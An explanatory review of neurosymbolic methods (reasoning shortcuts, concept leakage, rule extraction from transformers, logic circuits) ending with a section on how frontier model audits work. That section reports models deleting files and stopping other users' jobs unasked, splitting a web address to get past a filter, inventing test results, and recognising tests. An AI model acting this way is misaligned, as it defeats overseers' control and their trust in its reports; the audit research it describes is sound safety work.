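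Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and in the worst case every combination of concepts needs labels, which means about two million combinations for 21 yes/no concepts. A method that needs fewer labels uses a few labelled examples of each concept as prototypes and classifies new inputs by their similarity to these. According to the introduction by Marconato and colleagues, prototypes prevented shortcuts on digits and artificial scenes but not on the driving data. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) extends this approach.

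Training on several tasks at once also narrows the choice of concepts, because they must satisfy all the rules together. Another 2023 experiment trained three systems on three pairs of digits. When trained on sums alone, all three systems identified about zero per cent of the digits correctly, and when trained on products alone, between 38 and 78 per cent. When trained on both, they identified over 98 per cent correctly.

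Not every second task rules out the wrong mappings, though. Suppose the second task for the same two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, is to decide which digit of each pair is larger. Reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 still answers every question correctly. The introduction recommends asking for the product instead and says that this leaves only the correct mapping. That is not quite true for these two examples, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product.

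Reconstruction requires no labels. A second network has to redraw the input from the predicted concepts, which is impossible if 3 and 5 have both become 4. However, it can still redraw a 0 from the symbol "1" if the swap is consistent, so reconstruction eliminates merged concepts but not renamed ones. Used alone on MNIST-EvenOdd, it left all three systems scoring about zero on the digits. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to redraw everything in view.

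Ensembles can reveal shortcuts but do not remove them. The *bears* method trains several concept readers, usually five to ten, and pushes them towards different solutions that all fit the labels. In the XOR example, some readers would learn the correct mapping and others the reversed one. Their average would be close to 0.5 for each bit, a sign that the user should not rely on the names. On road scenes, the readers would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. People can then focus their labelling on the concepts where the readers disagree. The method requires training several networks, and agreement does not prove that a concept is correct, since all the readers may have found the same shortcut.

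A single network usually can't express this doubt, because most systems treat the concepts as independent. For a picture of 1 followed by a picture of 0, the network should split the probability evenly between "1, 0" and "0, 1". If it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 independently, a quarter of the probability goes to "1, 1", which has the wrong label. A newer system, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts step by step, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

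A July 2026 paper, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead changes how the rules connect to the network. Each network output corresponds to one definite statement, such as "the first picture shows 2 and the second shows 3". This is meant to stop a network from satisfying a rule with intermediate values that don't commit it to any digit.

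The main test used only the digits 0 to 4 and began with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three mappings fit these sums. The new method classified 41.1 per cent of digits correctly, about what a network would score if it recognised 0 and 1 and got the rest wrong. After the experimenters added 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, it reached 99.5 per cent. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 per cent and Logic Tensor Networks at 19.1 per cent.

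These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they seem. Once the data includes 0 + 2 = 2, only the correct mapping fits. The new method still scored 68.3 per cent, while an older system, NeurASP, scored 97.4. The remaining errors were failures of training, because a better solution was available. The printed rules also specify which digit each picture must show for a given sum, which comes close to labelling the concepts.

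In another test, the training data contained no labelled 6s, only the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never recognising a 9 in a rotated picture. The network trained with Semantic Loss did this and recognised no 6s, while the one trained with the new method recognised 92.3 per cent of them. On a second set of handwritten digits, the new method's figure was only 42.4 per cent. The experiments cover only digits and rules without variables, so they give little indication of how well the method would work on road scenes.

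*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds a soft preference during training, based on background knowledge about how concepts relate. Like any remedy that relies on extra knowledge, it works only if someone knows facts that distinguish the confused concepts.

### Concept leakage

A concept score can also be correct and still carry more information than the concept's name implies, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose two bird species both have yellow foreheads, and the concept network outputs 0.95 for one and 0.75 for the other. Both values mean "yes", but a classifier that receives the raw numbers can tell the species apart. Anyone who reads "yellow forehead" in the explanation won't know that the score also identified the species.

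Researchers measure it by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the score

max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

Here c is the predicted concept, c* is the true concept, and y is the class. I is mutual information, the amount of information one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before anything is known. If the two species are equally common, the true forehead colour gives no information about which one is in the picture, so the second term is 0. The scores 0.95 and 0.75 fully identify the species, so the first term and the leakage score are both 1.

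Another sign of leakage is that a model classifies more accurately than the true concepts alone would allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage by this comparison. LogicCBM may be an example, since it classified birds more accurately from photographs than from the true concept labels.

Leakage scores can mislead too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for the worst of four designs and 0.002 for the best. But the best design scores so low only because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

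*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by giving each training picture the concept labels of another picture and retraining the model. These labels carry no information about the image or its class, so good accuracy would have to come from leaked information. On this test and a second one, the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while the existing model LF-CBM leaked strongly because its last step uses continuous concept scores.

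*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models that round the scores to 0 or 1 before classification, which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.75. Rounding only partly solves the problem, since a network could still output 0 for one of the two yellow-headed species. It may also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models perform substantially worse when they must rely on their concepts alone. That is a good reason to allow extra information if the aim is accuracy, but it doesn't make the explanation more complete.

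Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a person replaces a leaky score with the true value, the extra information disappears and the prediction may get worse.

### Which systems are exposed

A system's exposure depends mostly on where its symbols come from.

| System | Source of the symbols | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable ILP on facts, ANDRE, Neural LP, DRUM | Given in the data | Neither failure |
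| Differentiable ILP on images | A digit recogniser | Shortcuts if the system learns which output means which digit |
| Neural theorem provers | Given names with learned vectors | Probably shortcuts |
| DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks | Networks trained mainly through the rules | Shortcuts |
| Logic explained networks on patient records | Given in the data | Neither failure |
| Logic explained networks and LogicCBM on images | Networks trained on concept labels | Mainly leakage |
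| Logic gate networks | Pixels or recorded features | Neither failure, but the inner gates have no names |

Neural theorem provers are a borderline case. Their facts have fixed names, but loose matching between vectors lets one symbol stand in for another. In their introduction, Marconato and colleagues consider these provers likely to be affected, but nobody has yet extended the theory to them.

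Symbols given in the data can still be wrong, as when a hospital records a diagnosis incorrectly, but training can't change what they refer to. The fairness proofs for logic gate networks, for example, concern a recorded attribute such as gender, which stays the same however the network is trained. But a proof that a car always stops for pedestrians relies on a network to identify them. If that network has learned the wrong concept, the car can fail to stop even if the proof is valid.

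## Reading rules out of trained transformers

Most of the methods described so far cannot start from a transformer language model, because it has no named predicates and no list of candidate rules. Early work avoided the problem by training a restricted kind of transformer that software can translate into code. More recently, researchers have described parts of ordinary trained transformers with rules or replaced a whole network with logic.

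### Transformers trained to become programs

Programs written in the language RASP can be compiled into transformer weights. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) builds on RASP but works in the opposite direction, training a modified transformer by gradient descent and then translating it into Python code.

An ordinary transformer mixes many pieces of information in each token's vector. A Transformer Program gives each variable its own part of the vector. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that with m variables of k possible values each, a token's input vector has mk entries, all 0 or 1. If the variables are a letter from a to d and a position from 1 to 4, the letter c in position 2 becomes 0010 0100. To read a variable, a part of the network uses a list of m switches, exactly one of which is on. Training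 starts with probabilities over these choices and gradually sharpens them until each choice is definite.

The method in *Learning Transformer Programs* learned effective programs for several artificial and real-world tasks, and a programmer can trace them with an ordinary debugger. However, the paper reports that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and that the method struggles with longer inputs. For many tasks, a person could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand, but training failed to find one.

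*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extended the framework to address its limited expressiveness and difficult training. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) reports that accuracy can still fall during training as the soft choices become discrete. It also warns that high accuracy on individual tokens can hide wrong answers. A program that gets each of ten tokens right 98 per cent of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right only 82 per cent of the time. One learned program correctly counted seven occurrences but could not output the result, because its list of possible answers did not include seven.

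Theorists have also studied which logical formulas a transformer can express. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) reviews this work, which shows what transformers could compute in principle but not what a particular model has learned.

### Rules for attention features

Adithya Bhaskar later joined the three researchers who developed Transformer Programs to write *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), which studies an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019. They consider the usual labels for features subjective and often incomplete, and tried to replace them with explicit rules for when a feature becomes active.

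Each attention layer contains several heads, which calculate their attention weights separately. For every head in GPT-2 small, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the head's output. For the input, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. They then calculated two kinds of score from the model's weights:

- The value score of an input feature k measures how strongly k raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to a position where k is active.
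- The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly feature q at the current position directs attention to positions where k is active.

If we ignore what the input autoencoder fails to capture, the output feature's activation is a sum over the current and earlier positions, or zero if that sum is negative. Each position contributes the attention it receives, multiplied by the strengths and value scores of its features.

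These scores give three kinds of rule. A *skip-gram rule* applies when k appears somewhere before q and both scores are positive. In the paper's example, "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", an earlier Canadian city makes "English" more likely after "speaks". An *absence rule* describes a word that suppresses the output; for example, "Montreal" earlier in the text could make "English" less likely. A *counting rule* depends on how often a pattern occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another.

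With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of q and k for each output feature. The extraction method for skip-gram rules narrows them down as follows:

1. Take the 100 input features with the highest value scores.
2. For each of these, take the 100 features that most strongly direct attention to it. This leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs by multiplying their two scores, or by measuring on a small set of texts how sensitive the output feature is to each pair's contribution to attention.
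4. Keep the top pairs and join them with OR, so that the feature counts as active if any pair matches.

The ranking by sensitivity detected more of the active cases with fewer pairs, but it also produced more false alarms.

### How well the rules predict a feature

Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on 100 features from each head. Each feature's test set contained the texts that activated it most strongly and an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. The rules worked best in the early layers, while features in higher layers needed more rules and still scored lower.

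Some features need far fewer rules. A single pair, "If ... then", accounts for most of the behaviour of one first-layer feature. Another feature responds to text about cars, and its rules include pairs such as "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat". It has more rules than the first feature, but they are easy to follow because they don't interact.

The test is fairly lenient, as Friedman and colleagues acknowledge. Random texts rarely resemble the ones that activate a feature, so an overly broad rule may go unnoticed. A rule that fires on every text containing "://" and then "com", for example, would look accurate unless the test included web addresses that leave the feature inactive. The test also ignores weak activations and records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly.

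A rule that scores high in the weights may not matter. In one of the top entries for the "If ... then" feature, the word "Both" is paired with features that seem to mark the 69th and 81st positions in a text. The texts in the experiment were only 64 tokens long, so those pairs could never have matched.

### Exceptions and counts

The web-address feature illustrates an absence rule. It normally becomes active at "com" after "://", but the word "twitter" suppresses it. The scores show why:

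| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Attention weights add up to 1, so attention that goes to "twitter" is not available for "://". Suppose both features have a strength of 1. When "://" receives all the attention, the sum is 0.119. If "twitter" takes 60 per cent, the sum falls to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 ≈ 0.043. Almost all the drop comes from the loss of attention to "://", because the value score of "twitter" is close to zero.

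A person who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would probably label it "end of a web address" and miss the exception. This risk is the best argument for extracting rules from the weights. The paper gives three different figures for the share of features with such a distractor: over a quarter, over a third and a majority. It also reports that these features are more common in higher layers.

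Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active in these texts on average. To test whether the distractor was the cause, the researchers added it to the beginning of texts that activated first-layer features. The average activation fell further as they added more copies, up to four.

Counting rules were harder to find, and the paper isolates only a few. One first-layer feature tends to become more active when the word "games" appears several times. An attention head can count by weighing a word's occurrences against a fixed marker at the start of the text. Suppose the marker has a weight of 4 and each "games" a weight of 1. A single "games" receives 1/5 of the attention, while four receive 4/8. A feature that needs more than 40 per cent of the attention would be inactive in the first case and active in the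 second.

Features were hard to describe with short rules for several reasons. In higher layers, a rule may need three or more parts, such as "[a] ... [b] ... [c]". Attention may also depend on several features at once, as when "then" attends to "If" only if the two are close together. In other cases, one feature attracts attention and another supplies the content. For example, a feature that responds to a preceding adjective might use position to find the previous word and meaning to recognise it as an adjective. The search would probably miss this because it looks for a single feature that does both.

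The rules also cover only part of the model. In the first layer, input features correspond to tokens, so a rule can name actual words. Later layers receive input that has passed through feedforward layers, which the method cannot describe exactly. The rules show what activates an output feature, but not what the feature does once it is active. A reader might learn that a feature responds to "If ... then" without learning how it affects the next word.

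### Converting a whole network into logic

In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) replaced every part of a trained transformer, including its attention, with logic. They converted DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, and the first half of BERT-base, which reads text in both directions. Each network has six blocks, and each block is an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. The main task was TweetEval-emotion, which involves assigning each tweet to one of four emotions and has 3,257 training tweets and 1,421 test tweets.

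In the circuit, each token has one of 64 states at the input to each block instead of a vector of continuous numbers. The readout token, from which the network reads its answer, has one of 16 states. Each word or word piece also has one of 256 fixed codes, shared with others that the network treats similarly. Predicates then take forms such as "this token is in state 12" or "head 3 selects at least two tokens with code 40".

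Li and colleagues converted each block by running the network on the training data and recording which predicates led to which new states. This produced a truth table with many missing rows, since most combinations never occurred. An algorithm then searched for a short OR of ANDs that fit the observed rows, allowing for some noise.

For example, let a mean "selects a word like 'cry'" and b mean "selects a word like 'happy'":

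| a | b | New state is "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Never observed |

Both "a" and "a and not b" fit the three observed rows, and the algorithm selects the shorter rule. The circuit would therefore output "sad" for a tweet about crying with happiness, regardless of what the original network would output. Short rules are easier to read, but they can differ from the network on unfamiliar inputs.

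### Attention as comparison or as a rule

Attention is difficult to convert into rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Li and colleagues assign short codes, with 16 possible values each, to the two tokens being compared, so a small table can list a score for every combination. They add the scores from a few such tables, including one for the distance between the tokens, to get a whole number.

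In *order selection*, a head selects every token whose score is within 3 of the highest. If four tokens score 9, 7, 6 and 4, it selects the first three. The circuit treats the selected tokens equally, whereas the original attention would have weighted them differently.

In *rule selection*, a learned rule decides whether one token selects another based on the two tokens' codes and positions, without comparing scores. Every step before the final vote is therefore a rule, but the decision about one token can't depend directly on how strongly another competes for attention. The "twitter" feature in GPT-2 relied on this competition, which may help explain why rule selection was less accurate on most tasks.

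### Working from the output down

The conversion starts with the last block and works backwards:

1. Define states for the readout token that separate the network's answers.
2. Define the states that enter the last block by what the block needs to produce those answers.
3. Fit the block's attention tables and rules to the original network's activity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each lower block, keeping only the distinctions that the circuit above uses.
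5. Run the complete circuit and refit its rules to the states it actually produces, because early mistakes change what later blocks receive.

In the last block, each true predicate adds or subtracts a whole number of votes for each class, and the class with the most votes is the prediction.

Li and colleagues prove that the circuit's error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of its blocks and its final vote, each measured on correct inputs. This limit can be loose. If the six blocks and the vote each had an error rate of 5 per cent, the limit would allow an overall error rate of up to 35 per cent.

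The circuit learns only from training examples that the original network classifies correctly. For DistilGPT2, these are 3,032 of the 3,257 tweets. In one run with order selection, this filtering raised accuracy from 66.4 to 68.3 per cent but lowered agreement with the network from 72.0 to 71.0 per cent. Filtering makes sense for building a good classifier, but it is a drawback for someone investigating the network, because the network's mistakes may be what they most need to understand.

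### Accuracy of the circuits

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The bag of words is a baseline that adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order. GLUE is a collection of language tasks, and the figures are averages over four of them: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), recognising duplicate questions (QQP), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA).

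| | DistilGPT2, emotion | BERT, emotion | DistilGPT2, GLUE | BERT, GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 74.7 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Circuit, order selection | 67.7 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
| Circuit, rule selection | 56.4 | 61.8 | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Bag of words | 64.0 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

With order selection, the DistilGPT2 circuit keeps about a third of the network's advantage over the bag of words on the emotions task, and the BERT circuit keeps a little under half. With rule selection, where every step before the vote is a rule, both circuits do worse than the bag of words.

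The GLUE averages also hide large differences between tasks. With order selection, the circuits beat the bag of words by about 3 to 4 points on duplicate questions and by 1.4 points on film reviews. On paraphrases and grammaticality, they scored about 67 per cent, slightly below the roughly 68 and 69 per cent they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

A test on 2,000 tweets from other tasks provides better evidence that the circuits capture something about the networks beyond word counts. The DistilGPT2 circuit with order selection agreed with the network on 62.3 per cent of these tweets, compared with 42.8 per cent for the bag of words. The circuit and the network still disagreed on more than a third of them.

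The conversion can also stop partway, leaving the lower blocks unchanged. The next table shows the effect on DistilGPT2 with order selection on the emotion task, with values in per cent.

| Blocks converted, from the top | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| Agreement with the network | 100 | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 78.6 | 74.6 | 71.1 |

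Converting only the top block barely changed DistilGPT2's average accuracy over the five tasks, which went from 78.8 to 78.9 per cent, with 92.6 per cent agreement. BERT's fell from 80.9 to 78.5 per cent, with 91.6 per cent agreement. These results are much better than those for full conversion, but the rules explain only the last step. Five neural blocks still determine each token's state, much as a neural network supplies the concepts for a logic explained network that classifies images.

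The other aim of the conversion is efficiency. Li and colleagues estimate from a simulated hardware design that a suitable FPGA could classify a text in 1.1 to 2.0 microseconds, compared with a measured 350 to 460 microseconds for the networks on a graphics card.

### Reading "So exhausted I could cry"

Li and colleagues show how to read the DistilGPT2 circuit with the tweet "So exhausted I could cry", followed by a crying emoji. The circuit correctly answers "sadness", 495 votes ahead of "joy". In the last block, 61 predicates are true. The three that favour sadness over joy most strongly all concern tokens that one attention head selects:

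| Predicate | Word in the tweet | Other words that share the code or state | Votes for sadness | Votes for joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A selected token has a certain code | exhausted | feel, feeling, alone | +75 | −19 |
| A selected token has another code | cry | bad, lack | +37 | −50 |
| A selected token is in a certain state | exhausted | heart, miss, lost | +79 | −3 |

These three predicates together contribute 263 votes to the lead, just over half of it. The other 58 predicates and any built-in preference between the classes supply the remaining 232.

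The reading shows which words mattered, but a bag-of-words model could also have identified "exhausted" and "cry". The head selects every token in this short tweet, so attention doesn't single any out. Two of the predicates depend on codes that are fixed for each word, whatever the context. The state in the third could reflect context, but a reader would have to work back through the earlier blocks to find out how "exhausted" got into that state.

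The labels are also imprecise. A list of words that share a code helps a reader guess the code's meaning but does not define it. For example, "exhausted" and "feeling" share a code, so the first predicate would also be true of a tweet about feeling wonderful, and other predicates would have to correct for this.

The votes in this reading describe the circuit exactly. But the circuit and the original network disagree on 29 per cent of the test tweets, so Li and colleagues' description of the circuit as a block-by-block account of the network is harder to accept.

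One DistilGPT2 circuit contains 228,101 literals (appearances of a predicate or its negation in a formula), too many for most people to read. Only 1,436 of these are in the rules that move tokens from state to state. Almost all the rest describe the codes and scores used in attention. The final vote uses 2,262 predicates.

The experiments cover six-block networks that classify texts of up to 64 tokens, and Li and colleagues leave text generation to future work. A text-generating model would probably be much harder to convert, because the method saves space by discarding every distinction that doesn't affect the final class. The emotion task has only four classes, whereas GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at every step, so far more distinctions affect its output.

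### Logic layers inside transformers

Some researchers put logic into transformers without trying to make them readable. A Princeton thesis, *Compact, Fast, and Low-Energy Language Modeling with Differentiable Logic Network Transformers* (2025), replaces the feedforward layers of a pretrained transformer with trained logic networks. The main purpose is to save memory, time and energy, and the thesis infers savings in all three. The resulting models performed about as well as the original on GLUE. Only the feedforward layers are replaced, so the models' attention is no easier to read than before.

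*Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, 2026) presents a logic unit that fits into many kinds of network, including transformers. A single number θ sets the unit's operation, whereas units in logic gate networks trained from scratch have a separate score for each gate. The unit applies AND if θ is below 0.25, XOR if θ is at least 0.75, and OR in between. Adding these units generally made networks learn faster and reach higher accuracy.

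### Symbolic structure in the model's vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied how language models store the information that rules would have to refer to. A model must represent which words a sentence contains and which are its subject and object, so a list of active features is not enough. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so adding up one vector per word gives the same total for both.

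The researchers tested whether models do this with a *tensor product representation*. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as "cats", each paired with a role, such as "subject". Every filler i has a vector fᵢ and its role has a vector rᵢ. Multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other gives a table of numbers for the pair, written fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ. The representation of the whole structure is

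W(sum of fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ over all pairs) + b

where W and b rescale and shift the result to fit the model's own vectors. In a simple case, let A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and let the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3), so the order is preserved.

To apply the method, a researcher chooses the roles, and training finds the vectors, W, and b that best reproduce the model's own vectors. The researcher then replaces the originals with these approximations and checks whether the model still gives the right answer.

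The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three kinds of sentence transformation, such as turning a statement into a question. McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input in every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original on all six, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

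The approximation also allows precise edits. Subtracting the vector for one filler in a role and adding the vector for another should make the model behave as if the input had changed. For example, the model should answer −14 to −2 + 3 × −4, and −34 after an edit that replaces 3 with 8. Such edits worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Another edit moved "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" so that it described the economists. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent, which is good evidence that the model uses this structure.

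The researchers also withheld some role-filler combinations, such as a particular word as the subject, when fitting the approximation. The fitted formula usually worked well on these combinations, although the results for arithmetic in GPT-OSS-20b were weaker. This suggests that the models combine roles and fillers systematically rather than storing each pair separately.

McCoy and colleagues also examined the vectors that seven language models produce for the full stop at the end of a sentence. A separately trained network could often reconstruct the whole sentence from this vector alone. For complex sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, it succeeded 71 per cent of the time with the model's own vector and 96 per cent with the formula's approximation. They infer that the models contain an imperfect version of a symbolic structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise. *Tensor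 Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a similar structure in a model trained on the board game Othello. The model's vectors combine a part for each square with a part for the colour of the piece.

The method works only if people know which roles to look for. The test inputs followed fixed patterns, so the researchers could work out a suitable role for each word in advance. There is no ready list of roles for ordinary conversation, and if the search for roles were automated, people would again have to work out what the roles mean.

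A pair such as "cats as subject" resembles a ground atom, subject(cats), so these results suggest that language models contain something logical rules could refer to. The results do not include the rules. For example, the formula describes how GPT-OSS-20b represents the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but not how it multiplies them.

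## How frontier language models are audited, and why logical rules are nearly absent

Developers of large language models publish many of their audit results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit of the company's most capable model at the time. Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that in April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work.

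The auditors looked for hidden goals, deception and attempts to get around human control. They generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and experts spent many hundreds of hours on the work. Some methods test the model's behavior, and others examine its internal activity.

### Tests run by other language models

The automated behavioural audit uses one language model, the investigator, to provoke bad behaviour in another, the target. The investigator works from about 1,150 scenarios, most of them written by people. It can play the user, write the target's instructions, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. It can also let the target work on a real but isolated computer. A judge model then reads the transcripts and scores the target on several dozen measures, such as whether it deceives users, flatters them or tries to preserve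 itself.

Anthropic ran every scenario twice, for a total of about 2,300 investigations. In one set, an earlier model with reduced safeguards was both investigator and judge, and in the other, Mythos Preview investigated and judged itself. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview graded itself leniently, and both sets ranked the tested models similarly.

Before employees could use Mythos Preview as a coding agent, a team spent 24 hours on about a dozen quick checks and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. But after employees began using early versions, there were a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it had not known how risky these versions were. The incidents happened during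 long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to imitate in Anthropic's behavioural audit.

### Looking at internal activity

For the internal analysis, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. They also built vectors for emotions and personality traits. They computed each emotion vector by comparing the model's activity on stories about characters who feel that emotion with its activity on other stories. To test whether a vector affects behaviour, they used steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activity at every token and observing what changes.

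Another tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe the activity at a single token in plain English. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and puts more trust in an idea that recurs across many tokens.

The researchers used the features to search training transcripts for worrying behaviour. They listed concepts in advance, including deception and cheating on tasks, and an automated process found a feature for each. A transcript was selected for review if a feature's peak activity fell in the top 1 per cent of a reference set. Another language model then grouped these transcripts and discarded the harmless ones, such as those where Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched a computer for the criteria used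 to score its work.

### Tracing destructive actions to a cause

The incidents raised the question of why the model sometimes took destructive steps that nobody had authorised. The researchers investigated an earlier version, in which the problem was more pronounced:

1. They collected real coding sessions in which the model had, for example, deleted files without being asked or overwritten another developer's work.
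2. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there repeatedly. This gave them a rate they could measure.
3. They noticed that the model was less likely to act destructively if it first wrote out some reasoning.
4. They steered the model with many different vectors and measured how often it reasoned first and how often it did damage.
5. They returned to transcripts without steering and compared the activity before destructive steps with the activity before harmless ones.

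Three groups of vectors had reliable effects.

| Vectors | Reasoning first, when strengthened | Destructive actions, when strengthened | Level before destructive actions without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions (peaceful, relaxed) | Less | More | Higher |
| Negative emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer | Lower |
| Careful traits (perfectionist, cautious, analytical) | More | Fewer | Lower |

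This is good evidence that the vectors have a causal effect on the behaviour, since steering them changes it and the last column makes it less likely that the effect is only a by-product of steering. Anthropic's explanation, that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once while negative ones make it stop and think, is more speculative. The finding also describes only a tendency, whereas a rule would specify the conditions under which the model will delete a file.

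### Whether the model recognises a test

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if it behaves well because it has recognised the test. The auditors used the activation verbalizer to look for signs of such recognition that never appeared in the model's own text. Excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, usually unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were unclear. In about 2,700 turns from employees' coding sessions, the figure was roughly 0.3 per cent.

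To see whether awareness of being tested affected the results, the researchers suppressed vectors related to being tested or watched. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly through helping users with harmful requests, but stayed below the level of two earlier Claude models without steering. Test awareness therefore seems to have made the results look somewhat better than they should, though not enough to reverse the comparison.

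### Later audits in 2026

By June, Anthropic relied more on descriptions in plain language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train an activation verbalizer, which turns a vector of internal activity into text. A second language model then tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the vector. However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable.

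Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two versions of one model that have different safeguards. During most of the later stages of training, Anthropic ran probes, simple detectors for chosen concepts, on every transcript. A Claude model with access to the natural language autoencoder then investigated the suspicious cases.

In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter had already rejected a web address. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command split the address into pieces so that the filter would not recognise it. The autoencoder described this as a trick to get past the filter. The command itself is strong evidence of that, so the description mostly confirms what a careful reader could work out.

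Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a larger behavioural audit of about 4,100 investigations. The Claude investigator again examined transcripts that had raised concern, mostly from an early version of the model. Its findings fell into ten patterns, including omitting important caveats and making things up. In one session, the model reported that its second strategy for a computer game had won "decisively" in test runs. The model could not run code, and the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was inventing the experiment.

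Anthropic released the next pair of models in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card again has a section on internal analysis, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card also covers impossible tasks, escapes from isolated computers and whether the model tries to protect its goals from training.

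### What an outside evaluator sees

Outside evaluators usually have less access to a model and less information about it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before release under an unpaid agreement. It could give the model tasks through an API, and Anthropic answered a questionnaire and made a researcher available for an interview. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked. It based this largely on a test in which the model speeds up the training of a small language model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

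This evaluation measured the model's ability to do AI research, so it did not need tools for inspecting the model's internals. An evaluator with the same access who suspected deception could test the model's behaviour but could not examine its features or extract rules from its weights. People without that access can assess only the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, assesses how transparent the June card is and how far readers can verify it, and compares it with cards from OpenAI and Google.

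### Rules and circuits in the system cards

The tables of contents of the April, June and September cards list no section on learned rules or logic circuits. Neither do the following pages, which include the main descriptions of internal analysis, mention any use of them:

| Card | Pages searched |
|---|---|
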